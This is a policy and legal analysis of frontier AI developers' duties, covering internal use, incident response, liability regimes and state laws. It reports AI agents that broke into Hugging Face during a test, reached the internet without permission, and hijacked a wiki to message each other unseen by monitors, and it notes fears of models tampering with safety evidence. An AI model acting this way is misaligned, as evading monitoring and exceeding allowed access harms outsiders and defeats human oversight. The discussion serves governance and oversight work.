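### Whether internal use needs the same permission

In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. They were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its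 releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

Anthropic is right about this. The duty not to endanger outsiders doesn't depend on whether the developer has any customers, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026. Internal use avoids some dangers, since no stranger can misuse the model and the developer can switch it off. But a company's staff may run it with fewer safeguards and give it much wider access. If employees run 500,000 sessions of the invented agent without its usual protections, and it fails 20 times as often as the public version, it will damage about 100 outside systems, as many as the public version would in ten million sessions.

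An internal model can also affect later models, which a customer's agent rarely has the opportunity to do. Anthropic warns that AI systems used extensively inside AI companies might influence how their successors are trained and tamper with the evidence people use to judge whether they are safe.

So internal use needs the same kind of permission, but with different conditions. A filter that stops strangers from getting help with weapons matters less inside the company, while limits on what the model can access and live monitoring matter more. OpenAI's framework partly reflects this. It requires safeguards against misuse before a model with High ability in biology is released to outside users. For High ability in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated internal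 deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

Monitoring internal use is expensive but feasible. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, the system stops the process. A company with similar models and resources would now need a good explanation for running them without monitoring.

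Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some internal models, including any that carry out large-scale research with full autonomy. Between reports, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed. This informs the public but doesn't require anyone else to agree to internal use, and the model may have been running for weeks before the analysis appears. A model that can break into other companies' systems could do damage on its first day of use. Before then, its developer should prepare a safety case and show it to someone outside the project who has the authority to block its use.

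## Acting on harm and new evidence after deployment

A developer deploys a model based on a forecast, which real use may prove wrong. Suppose the developer releases the invented agent under a limit of one damaged outside system per 100,000 sessions, or about eight a month, and then confirms 16 in the first month.

An agent exactly at the limit would have only about a 1% chance of damaging 16 or more systems in a month, so bad luck is a poor explanation. The developer's best estimate is now one in 52,000, so it can no longer show that it meets the condition for deployment. Its permission has lapsed, even if it tested the agent properly and did nothing wrong.

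### Monitoring, restricting and withdrawing

The developer has to bring the risk back under the limit, and it may choose the least disruptive measure that works immediately. If 14 of the 16 incidents happened after customers connected the agent to a supplier's network, blocking those connections would leave about two incidents a month, and everyone else could keep using the agent. If the incidents have nothing in common, the developer should suspend the agent while it looks for the cause. At the current rate of incidents, outsiders lose about $740,000 a week, while the agent's benefits are worth about $400,000 a week. Suspension is therefore justified even under Hand's formula, which gives no extra weight to outsiders' losses.

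If half the victims never found out whose agent was responsible, the true number of incidents was 32, so the developer can't just wait for complaints. It should search its logs for sessions that reached machines outside the customer's control, and label the agent's traffic so that other firms can recognise it.

Even extensive monitoring can miss conspicuous activity. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and passed messages to one another there for two months, in roughly 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers found the posts, which none of the monitoring in place had caught.

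### Warning and repair after the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so there was no release to withdraw. But the case is unusually well documented and shows what a developer has to do once its models have harmed an outsider. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed or did |
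|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage, then rebuilt the affected software and resumed testing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
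| 20 July | OpenAI connected its own models to the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a full technical report |

OpenAI went public within about a day of making the connection, which is hard to fault, but it had failed earlier. Some employees had seen the warning signs, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or what it meant. OpenAI also had monitors that would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but it wasn't running them on these tests.

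OpenAI described this failure in two slightly different ways on the same day. In its technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", as quoted in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In the accompanying blog post, it changed "could" to "should". Only with "should" did OpenAI admit falling short, since a company that could have acted sooner may still have taken reasonable care.

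Because of the delay, Hugging Face had to warn its users without knowing who had attacked it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised them to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity. For five days, neither the company nor its users could rule out that the attacker was a criminal who meant to sell what he had taken. A developer that suspects its model has entered someone else's system should therefore tell the system's owner straight away, even if it is still investigating.

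OpenAI's response extended beyond its own network. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) says it shut down and encrypted the unreleased model that was mainly responsible, reported the software flaws the model had exploited to the vendor, and gave Hugging Face access to models for improving its defences. It also found that agents had used four accounts on four other services, and said it would notify the services' owners. It set clearer internal rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

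Instead of suing OpenAI, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked it to release the full record of what the agents did and to commit $100 million of computing power to help the community build defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. Such records can contain working attacks and other people's passwords, which is a good reason not to publish everything. Letting independent researchers study them is a reasonable substitute, and METR and Redwood Research published their own investigation on the same day as OpenAI's report.

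Delangue's restraint does not settle the claims of the people who owned the other accounts, because Hugging Face can waive only its own claim to compensation.

### Incidents that fall outside the EU's definition

In the European Union, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. The code of practice that OpenAI has signed adds deadlines, which start when the provider becomes aware of the incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The first report may leave gaps as long as the provider records what it doesn't yet know.

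These categories mostly describe results, and the wiki takeover had no measurable result of that kind. Nobody lost data or money, so it had no obvious deadline. Yet agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to cooperate on a stranger's website, which other developers and the authorities would want to know. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission, but the Commission wouldn't say when. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that Reuters found the company's leaders had known about the takeover for weeks before they confirmed it.

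The rules may not cover unreleased models at all. The reporting duty applies once a provider has placed a model on the market, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal prototype. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether the exemption still covers a model that breaks out of a laboratory test. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use might count as placing a model on the market and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty".

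Another gap concerns less capable models. CERRE's *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025) notes that providers of general-purpose models without systemic risk have no comparable duty to monitor them or report incidents. The Act also does not require those providers and the companies that build on their models to tell each other about serious incidents. A company selling the hypothetical agent might therefore learn of a dangerous fault that the maker of the underlying model never hears about.

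It would be better to define a reportable incident by what the model did. A developer could report every case in which its model entered or changed an outside system without permission, even if it caused no damage. Minor cases could go into a monthly summary. The reporting deadline should be counted from when any employee first sees the behaviour, because otherwise a company gains time by being slow to understand its own alerts.

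In September 2026, OpenAI adopted a voluntary scheme for reporting misalignment in its models. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. This is an improvement, but OpenAI itself still decides how the rules apply. EU incident reports go to authorities, not the public, so a developer must also warn the people affected.

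### Duties that need no earlier wrong

A developer that has taken adequate care still has duties when its model does harm. A careless developer has these duties and some others.

| Duty after harm | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the risk to an acceptable level | Yes | Yes |
| Warn the people affected and report the incident | Yes, because it knows something they need to know | Yes |
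| Fix the fault and help to undo the damage | Yes | Yes |
| Pay for the damage | Disputed | Yes |
| Do the tests it skipped, admit the failure and change the practice behind it | Doesn't arise | Yes |

Ross's duty to make amends applies only to someone who has done wrong, so it can't settle the disputed case. An old shipping case offers another reason to pay.

In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, when a violent storm blew up, with winds reaching 50 miles an hour. No tug would come. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock, replacing lines as they broke or wore through, sometimes with stronger ones. The waves kept throwing the ship against the dock, causing damage that a jury later valued at $500. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota held that the crew had shown good judgement but that the ship's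 owner still had to pay for the damage.

Lawyers call this an incomplete privilege, meaning that a person may do the act but must pay for the damage. The dock's owners could not demand that the ship leave, but they could claim the $500. The court compared the crew to a starving man, who does nothing wrong by taking food to stay alive but should pay for it when he can.

The court made the ship's owner pay because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. If the lines had parted without anyone's negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock, the owner would have owed nothing. Justice Lewis dissented, arguing that someone who builds a dock and contracts with ships accepts the risk of storms. He also thought it arbitrary for liability to depend on the crew's replacing the lines, since by the majority's reasoning the owner would have owed nothing if the crew had used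 the strongest lines from the start.

A developer could face much the same choice as the crew. Suppose it discovers a fault in the invented agent while 40 hospitals are using it to move patient records. Stopping the agent at once would corrupt the records. Letting it finish would take six hours and would probably damage two outside firms' systems. The developer may well be right to let it finish, but should then pay those firms their $400,000.

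An ordinary release is less like *Vincent*, because the developer doesn't choose to sacrifice anyone in particular. A court might treat each incident as an accident, as if a mooring line had broken. But a developer that runs ten million sessions a year knows that some firms will suffer damage, and it carries on because the agent is worth more than the damage costs. It has less excuse than the shipowner, because no storm forced it to act and the outside firms had no contract with it, so they never accepted the kind of risk Lewis had in mind. The moral case for compensating them is therefore strong, even if the legal precedent doesn't quite cover these incidents.

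The developer also has less protection than the ship had. The Minnesota court cited a Vermont case in which a dock owner had to pay for casting off a boat that had moored there in bad weather, whereas a firm that blocks the invented agent from its network owes the developer nothing.

### Negligence and strict liability

After the Hugging Face intrusion, the law firm Clyde & Co wrote that legal responsibility will probably stay with the organisations that develop, deploy or control a model, however autonomously it acted (*When AI Becomes the Threat Actor*, 2026). That leaves open whether the developer must pay only when it was careless (negligence) or whenever its model causes harm (strict liability).

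Ramakrishnan defends a modified form of negligence. One of his main reasons is that it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose the invented agent earns its developer $8 million a year and has its access list, which costs $5 million a year, but still causes $4 million of damage to 20 outside systems. Under negligence, a careful developer makes $3 million. Under strict liability, it must also pay for the damage, so it loses $1 million and withdraws the agent, even though the agent's $21 million of benefits far exceed its total cost of $9 million.

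This argument is weaker when the people who benefit are customers, because the developer can charge them more to cover the $4 million, which comes to only 40 cents a session. It is stronger when much of the benefit goes to those who pay nothing, such as firms that are safer because the agent finds and reports flaws in widely used software.

Strict liability gives developers a reason to consider how much they use a risky model, as well as how carefully they use it. If the developer doubles its sessions to 20 million, outsiders' losses double to $8 million, but under negligence a careful developer pays none of that. Strict liability also means victims don't have to prove carelessness.

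Ramakrishnan would address the problem of proof by adding a malfunction doctrine to negligence law. If a model did something that closely resembles a crime or an intentional wrong, such as hacking a server, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could still find that the developer took enough care and award nothing. He would also let victims claim for some purely financial and emotional injuries.

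In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks from AI, offered American states two model bills. One of them, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm above certain thresholds, including 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage within a year. Significant disruption of critical infrastructure would also count. A developer couldn't avoid liability by arguing that the model had acted on its own, or shift the liability to its customers by contract.

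Oddly, the thresholds mean that a developer whose model did $1.1 billion of damage would have to pay however careful it had been, while one whose model did $900 million might owe nothing under the bill. Limiting strict liability to disasters makes some sense, because victims are least able to absorb those losses. But a developer may not be able to afford them either, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes unless it must also carry insurance or get someone's approval before it deploys.

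The Future of Life Institute's other bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat frontier models as products and require the victim to show a defect. Courts would consider how well the developer had tested the model, whether people could realistically stop it, and whether the developer had monitored, fixed or withdrawn it after release. In practice, courts would ask many of the same questions as in a negligence case.

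Both approaches can discourage a developer from looking for risks. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability gives companies a reason not to investigate and disclose new risks, and concludes that they need outside regulation before release. Strict liability removes part of the problem because the case no longer depends on an embarrassing internal memo, but a developer would still gain by having no logs that link its agent to the damage. The product liability bill would address this sensibly by requiring developers to keep test results and logs for at least six years and allowing a court to hold missing records against them.

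### New European rules and existing English law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even when they are not at fault, and it now covers AI and other software. According to HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*, victims will find it easier to get evidence from manufacturers. In some cases, courts will presume that a product was defective or caused the damage unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

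The directive protects people much better than businesses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries to people but not for money that the agent loses. The directive also excludes property used only for professional purposes. It would therefore do little for the outside firms in the invented example, though it might help someone whose family photographs the agent deleted. The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) still allows other claims under national law, including those based on fault.

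Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised EU Product Liability Directive into national law. In June, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted draft bills in only about a third of them. The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market after 8 December, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. If a country misses the deadline, a victim generally can't sue a company under the directive alone. European lawmakers also disagree about whether AI needs its own liability rules, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

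English law deals with harm from AI mainly through contract and negligence. In 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, backed by the Ministry of Justice, published a legal statement on the subject. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce's view is that courts can adapt existing law case by case. Strict product liability generally applies only when the AI is part of a physical product, such as a self-driving car, though the Law Commission is reviewing how the law treats software.

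The taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. If "insufficiently tested" includes uses the developer should have tested, a developer could avoid the duty by not testing. The taskforce also thinks a developer might be liable for creating a "source of danger" if it knowingly released a dangerous model without suitable safeguards, but expects such cases to be rare. It compares developers to knife makers, who know that some customers will commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage.

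A company that sends out safety updates may be more likely to owe a duty of care under English law, according to the taskforce. This could tempt a developer to leave a known fault unrepaired. Doing so would be unwise, because it makes injuries more likely and would count against the developer if a court found that it owed a duty anyway.

For the 20 firms that lose $4 million in spite of adequate care, the rules compare as follows.

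| Rule | Who bears the $4 million |
|---|---|
| Negligence, in America or England | The firms |
| Negligence with Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine | The firms, unless a jury infers that the developer was careless |
| General strict liability | The developer |
| Catastrophic harm bill | The firms, unless the agent seriously disrupts critical infrastructure |
| Frontier product liability bill | The developer if a court finds the agent defective; otherwise the firms |
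| EU directive | The firms, for business property and data |

Most of these rules leave the loss with people who had no say in the release. Strict liability is fairer for limited losses like these, because the developer can spread the cost over ten million sessions, while a small firm may struggle to absorb $200,000. Until the law requires this, a developer can promise to pay outsiders for such losses. This would cost 40 cents a session, which is a modest amount to pay to be able to justify the release to them.

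### Weights that nobody can recall

Most duties after harm assume that the developer still controls the model, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. The developer can take the file off its website or publish a corrected version, but it can't delete other people's copies or make anyone install the correction. A government order would have the same limits. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a California bill that includes a power to suspend a model's release, and these limits would apply to orders under that power too.

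A fault costs outsiders much more when the developer cannot suspend the agent. Suppose a hidden fault causes 16 incidents a month. If the developer offers the agent as a service and suspends it after a month, outsiders lose $3.2 million. If the developer has published the weights and people keep using them for three years, the fault causes 576 incidents and outsiders lose about $115 million.

The developer should therefore spend more on testing before it publishes. If there is a 10% chance of such a fault and a test would find it 80% of the time, the test is worth about $256,000 for the hosted agent and $9.2 million for the published one, counting only the losses it prevents. A developer may reasonably skip a $1 million test only if it can withdraw the agent later.

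It also makes sense to offer a model as a service for some months before publishing it, so that the developer can learn from real use while it can still act on what it finds. A clean record as a service is limited evidence of safety, because it depends partly on safeguards that people can remove from the published version. The developer should publish only if the risk would be acceptable without those safeguards, and with the better tools that people will probably have in a few years. Otherwise, the developer can give selected researchers access under an agreement or publish a less capable model.

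The two model bills would make developers answer for some of what happens after publication. Under the product liability bill, a developer couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming a change to the model, such as the removal of safeguards, if it should have known that publication would make that change possible. The catastrophic harm bill has a rule for published weights that covers reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. The five-year limit is arbitrary because the weights will be just as available in the sixth year, although other models may have made them obsolete by then.

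Published weights can also help people respond to harm. Hugging Face investigated the July intrusion with open models on its own systems, so it didn't have to depend on the company whose agents had attacked it. And if equally capable weights are already public, publishing another set may add little risk. A developer can count both points in favour of publishing, but it should compare its model with weights that people can already download, not the ones a rival plans to release. The rival may change its mind after the developer has published, and the developer can't take its own weights back.

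## Making the duties enforceable in law

A company has to decide correctly the first time whether to publish model weights, because it can never recall them. So far, only its own managers and, after harm has occurred, a court hold it to this duty. A legislature can change this by making the duties legal requirements, but it must then decide who can enforce them.

### Who can demand performance

Suppose a statute requires the developer of the invented agent to include the access list, but the developer omits it to save $5 million a year. If the developer owes this duty only to the state, a regulator can insist on the list, but outside firms can only ask the regulator to act. If the developer also owes it to those firms, any of them can go to court without waiting for the regulator. In Hohfeld's terms, whoever is owed the duty holds a claim, which they can also waive. If only the regulator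 holds a claim, it can grant an exemption or accept a lenient settlement, leaving the firms with nothing to enforce.

*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of protection in governments' own use of AI: an "agency duty", which officials owe within their chain of command, and a right that an affected person can invoke. North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but the same document says it creates no enforceable right. If an official forgets to send the notice, the official has broken a rule, but the person who should have received it cannot use that rule to complain.

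Gaikwad and colleagues propose asking four questions about any AI rule: whom the AI affects, which harm the rule tracks, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to put things right. A rule that covers only the first two helps the state see a problem but gives nobody a way to respond. In North Carolina, duties to keep records of the state's AI systems were already in force, but specific protections for people challenging AI-influenced decisions were still advisory. The researchers worry that the records may win the public's trust before those protections exist, though they present this as a risk that still needs testing.

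Laws on frontier AI mostly leave enforcement to a government office. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) lets only the state's attorney general sue a developer for penalties. Members of the public can report a dangerous incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but they can't make anyone act on the report. Employees, however, can go to court if a developer punishes them for raising a serious danger.

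There are good reasons to give a regulator the main role. If a planned release would expose ten million outside firms to an expected loss of only $2 each, none of them would hire a lawyer. A regulator can act for all of them and demand evidence that no single firm could get. But regulators may be short of staff or reluctant to confront a powerful company. A sensible compromise would let an affected firm require the regulator to investigate and give reasons for its decision, and let a court review that decision.

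The law must also put the duty on the company that can fulfil it. In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that deploy their systems, and concluded that responsibility should sit with those best able to prevent harm. A customer of the invented agent can limit what it connects the agent to, but only the developer can retrain the agent or build the access list. A contract that made the customer responsible for everything would therefore include duties that only the developer could carry out.

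### What developers may owe their own users

Someone who has relied on an AI assistant for months may have a stronger claim on its developer than a stranger does. Lange (2026) argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* that the developers of such assistants are fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, exercises judgement over matters central to someone else's welfare and must act in that person's interest. Fiduciaries owe duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

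Lange starts from the imbalance of power between developer and user. The developer decides how the assistant behaves and what it remembers, and can change either at any time. The user can't inspect the training or check whose interests it serves, and comes to depend on the assistant as conversations and personal details accumulate. This imbalance alone doesn't make the developer a fiduciary, because employers have similar power over their staff without being fiduciaries. The developer must also have undertaken to act in the user's interest. According to Lange, it does so by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned and invites people to rely on it. Fiduciary law typically treats such undertakings as binding even when the contract disclaims them.

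A duty of loyalty is more demanding than a general duty of care. Suppose the invented agent's developer finds that a chattier version leads customers to run 10% more sessions without getting any more done. The change damages nothing, so a duty of care probably permits it. A loyal fiduciary couldn't make it, because it would profit by wasting the time of people who trusted it. Lange holds that a developer can breach these duties even if no user comes to harm. Similarly, in trust law, a trustee who secretly buys the trust's property does wrong even if the price is fair.

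The argument's weakest step is inferring a binding undertaking from friendly design. A good waiter is attentive without promising to put the diner's interests before the restaurant's. The argument is much more convincing for an AI companion or health adviser than for an office agent, although Lange thinks a general-purpose assistant also qualifies if someone uses it for months and trusts it with personal information. A court would also have to reconcile the duty with the duty directors already owe their company.

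Fiduciary duties would not protect outsiders, and could even harm them if developers took loyalty to their customers too far. An agent built to serve only its customer might well break into a supplier's server to recover the customer's file. Lawyers owe their clients loyalty but may not commit crimes for them, and a statute that imposed fiduciary duties on developers would need to set the same limit.

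### Whether states must regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone preventing harm that could be serious and irreversible. They argue that this is a general principle of international law, and that the human right to life requires states to take active steps against threats to life. If both claims are correct, a state can't excuse inaction by saying that nobody knows how likely extinction is.

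The first claim is open to dispute, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the principle requires. Precaution can also support the opposite conclusion. If Bostrom is right that superintelligence could prevent most of the 170,000 deaths each day, delaying it also causes irreversible harm.

Still, a state that is unsure which course is more dangerous has reason to investigate rather than do nothing, just as a developer does before releasing an untested model. A government can hardly investigate if companies may refuse to tell it what their models do, so even a cautious reading of the argument supports a legal power to obtain evidence. The argument doesn't settle whether the state should also approve each model.

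### What the existing laws require

California's legislature first passed a demanding bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and imposed duties on the companies that supplied them with computing power. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, found that the most demanding American proposals have failed, while modest ones that match companies' existing practices have become law.

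California adopted SB 53 in September 2025, New York adopted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December, and Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026. The version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed would have barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), but the final version relies on disclosure instead.

| Law | Before release, the developer must | Who checks | Can a developer release a model that officials think too dangerous? |
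|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce its systemic risks | The EU's AI Office, and usually outside evaluators if the developer follows the Code of Practice | Only until the European Commission orders it to restrict or withdraw the model |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | State officials; outside evaluation is optional, but the developer must disclose whether it took place | Yes, if it has made the required disclosures |
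| New York's RAISE Act | Meet similar disclosure duties | A state oversight office; outside evaluation is optional | Yes, on the same basis |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Meet similar disclosure duties | An independent auditor, every year | Yes, on the same basis |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission could enforce them from August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements.

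California's penalties are much smaller, at most $1 million, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The law's main duties fall on companies with annual revenue of more than $500 million, and a company at that threshold takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined $600 million in Europe for breaking comparable rules.

A fine deters only if it is large compared with what a developer saves by breaking the law. Suppose a company would save $3 million by skipping a required check, and officials catch one offender in four. The fine would have to exceed $12 million to make skipping the check unprofitable. A $1 million fine would have an expected cost of $250,000, so compliance would depend mostly on the company's concern for its reputation and its staff's willingness to obey the law. A power to halt the release until the company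 had done the check would deter better, because it would remove the reason for skipping it.

### Which models the laws cover

The three state laws apply to models that took more than 10²⁶ basic calculations to train. The EU's strictest duties start at 10²⁵, and its AI Office can extend them to smaller models it considers dangerous enough. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10²⁶ and about 15 between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

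Brookings, however, says that no current model is above the higher line. The disagreement shows a practical problem with the threshold. Outsiders have to estimate a number that developers often keep to themselves, so a regulator should be able to demand it.

The amount of computation is also only a rough guide to danger. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that too broad a definition imposes unnecessary rules on fairly harmless models. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, however, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the ones it covered. New York's legislators faced this problem after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful model made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. They added distilled models to their bill but later removed them. CSIS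 suggests they saw that other techniques could produce small, powerful models that the wording would miss.

The state laws also concentrate on disasters, which they define as incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The invented agent's $20 million a year is far below that threshold. If its developer is a start-up, the laws' main duties probably don't apply to it. Outside firms would then rely on negligence law, which mostly helps them after the damage is done. States with a detailed statute on frontier models therefore still have a reason to keep a general duty of care.

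### Voluntary promises and borrowed powers

The United States has no comparable federal statute. After Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House considered requiring a review of the most capable models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed in June instead set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government early access. Five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have separately agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate models before release.

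The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment may wrong the people who relied on it, as Ross's duty to keep promises implies, but officials can't fine it unless some other law makes the promise binding. Voluntary testing is also least reliable when it is most needed, because a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

Governments can sometimes restrict a model under existing laws written for other purposes. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the federal government used export controls to block people who weren't American citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. This shows how quickly a state can interrupt deployment. But export controls exist to protect national security. They don't specify what a developer must do to make a model acceptable, and they don't protect an outside firm in Ohio from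 an agent that an American is running.

### Disclosure or prior approval

SB 53 is the best test so far of a law based mainly on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to putting such laws into practice, explains SB 53 as a response to an "evidence dilemma". If policymakers act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious danger. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, so that officials can check it and write better rules later.

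AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, also supports starting with mandatory transparency, because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. Mandatory publication also makes a company answerable for departing from its policy, whereas it could quietly abandon an internal one.

SB 53's first-year results are mixed. It inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, so other legislators evidently found it workable. It has been less successful at producing evidence about the most worrying events. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan writes in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, met the law's threshold for a report to the government. Much of what the public knows about these incidents came from companies that disclosed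 it voluntarily. Bauer-Kahan has a reason to stress SB 53's faults because she is promoting a bill to strengthen it, but Singer and colleagues also conclude that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

*Trust but Verify* calls SB 53 a critical first step and says others should follow. It recommends a stronger model evaluation system and preparation for AI that fully automates AI research. Several of its contributors have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in the subject, including Anthropic and the California office that receives incident reports, though it is hard to see which side this would favour.

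Disclosure protects people only if someone who reads it can do something about the danger. A customer who learns that an agent often exceeds its permissions can buy a different one, and an insurer can charge its developer more. An outside firm can read the same disclosure and remain just as exposed, so disclosure helps that firm mainly if it leads a regulator or a court to act.

Prior approval gives an official the chance to act before anyone is hurt, but it also delays every safe model. With its access list, the invented agent brings $21 million of benefits a year and does $4 million of damage, and the list costs $5 million, leaving a net gain of $12 million. A three-month review would therefore cost society about $3 million, plus the reviewers' pay. If there is a 10% chance of a hidden flaw that would do $40 million of damage, and the reviewers would find it 80% of the time, the review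 prevents an expected loss of $3.2 million, which barely covers its cost. If the flaw would do $500 million of damage, the review prevents an expected loss of $40 million and is clearly worth the delay.

Requiring approval before deployment makes a great deal of sense for a model that could cause a disaster, but little for an ordinary office agent. A law could let most developers deploy after disclosure and require approval only for models with specified dangerous abilities. It could set a lower danger threshold for models with published weights than for hosted services, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

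### Broad duties and detailed rules

A statute can state a general duty, such as keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, or list specific precautions. General duties cover dangers that nobody foresaw. If a rule required developers to disconnect test environments from the internet and a model escaped through an engineer's phone, the developer might have followed the rule. But if it also had a general duty to contain the model, it would have to explain why it hadn't thought of the phone.

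Developers may object that a general duty is too vague to follow, because a company could spend heavily on safety, suffer an accident anyway, and learn only from a judge that it should have done something else. This is a serious problem in a field with few established practices. However, British employers have worked for decades under a duty to do what is reasonably practicable, and in most ordinary cases they can find out what that means from HSE's guidance and accepted good practice.

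The EU combines the two approaches. The AI Act gives developers of the most capable models four broadly worded duties, covering evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity, and the Code of Practice supplies the details. A code is easier to revise than a statute as the technology changes.

Developers may treat the code as the most they have to do. A law can prevent this by treating compliance as good evidence of care, but not as a complete defence. A developer that has followed the code should normally avoid liability, but it shouldn't be able to use compliance as a defence if it knew of a serious danger that the code left out.

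### A proposed duty to prevent harm in Britain

Britain has a respected testing body, AISI, but no statute on frontier AI. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. AISI can't insist on seeing a new model before release, or make a company act when they disagree about a model's safety.

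The committee lists ten gaps. Britain has no legal definition of which harms and risks are acceptable, no power to make developers provide models for testing, no independent check on their safety claims, and no requirement for evidence of safety before release. Controls on training, containment and internal use are too weak, as are safeguards for irreversible releases. Developers have no duty to report incidents, and officials lack the power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also finds that whistleblower protection and the arrangements for liability and redress are inadequate.

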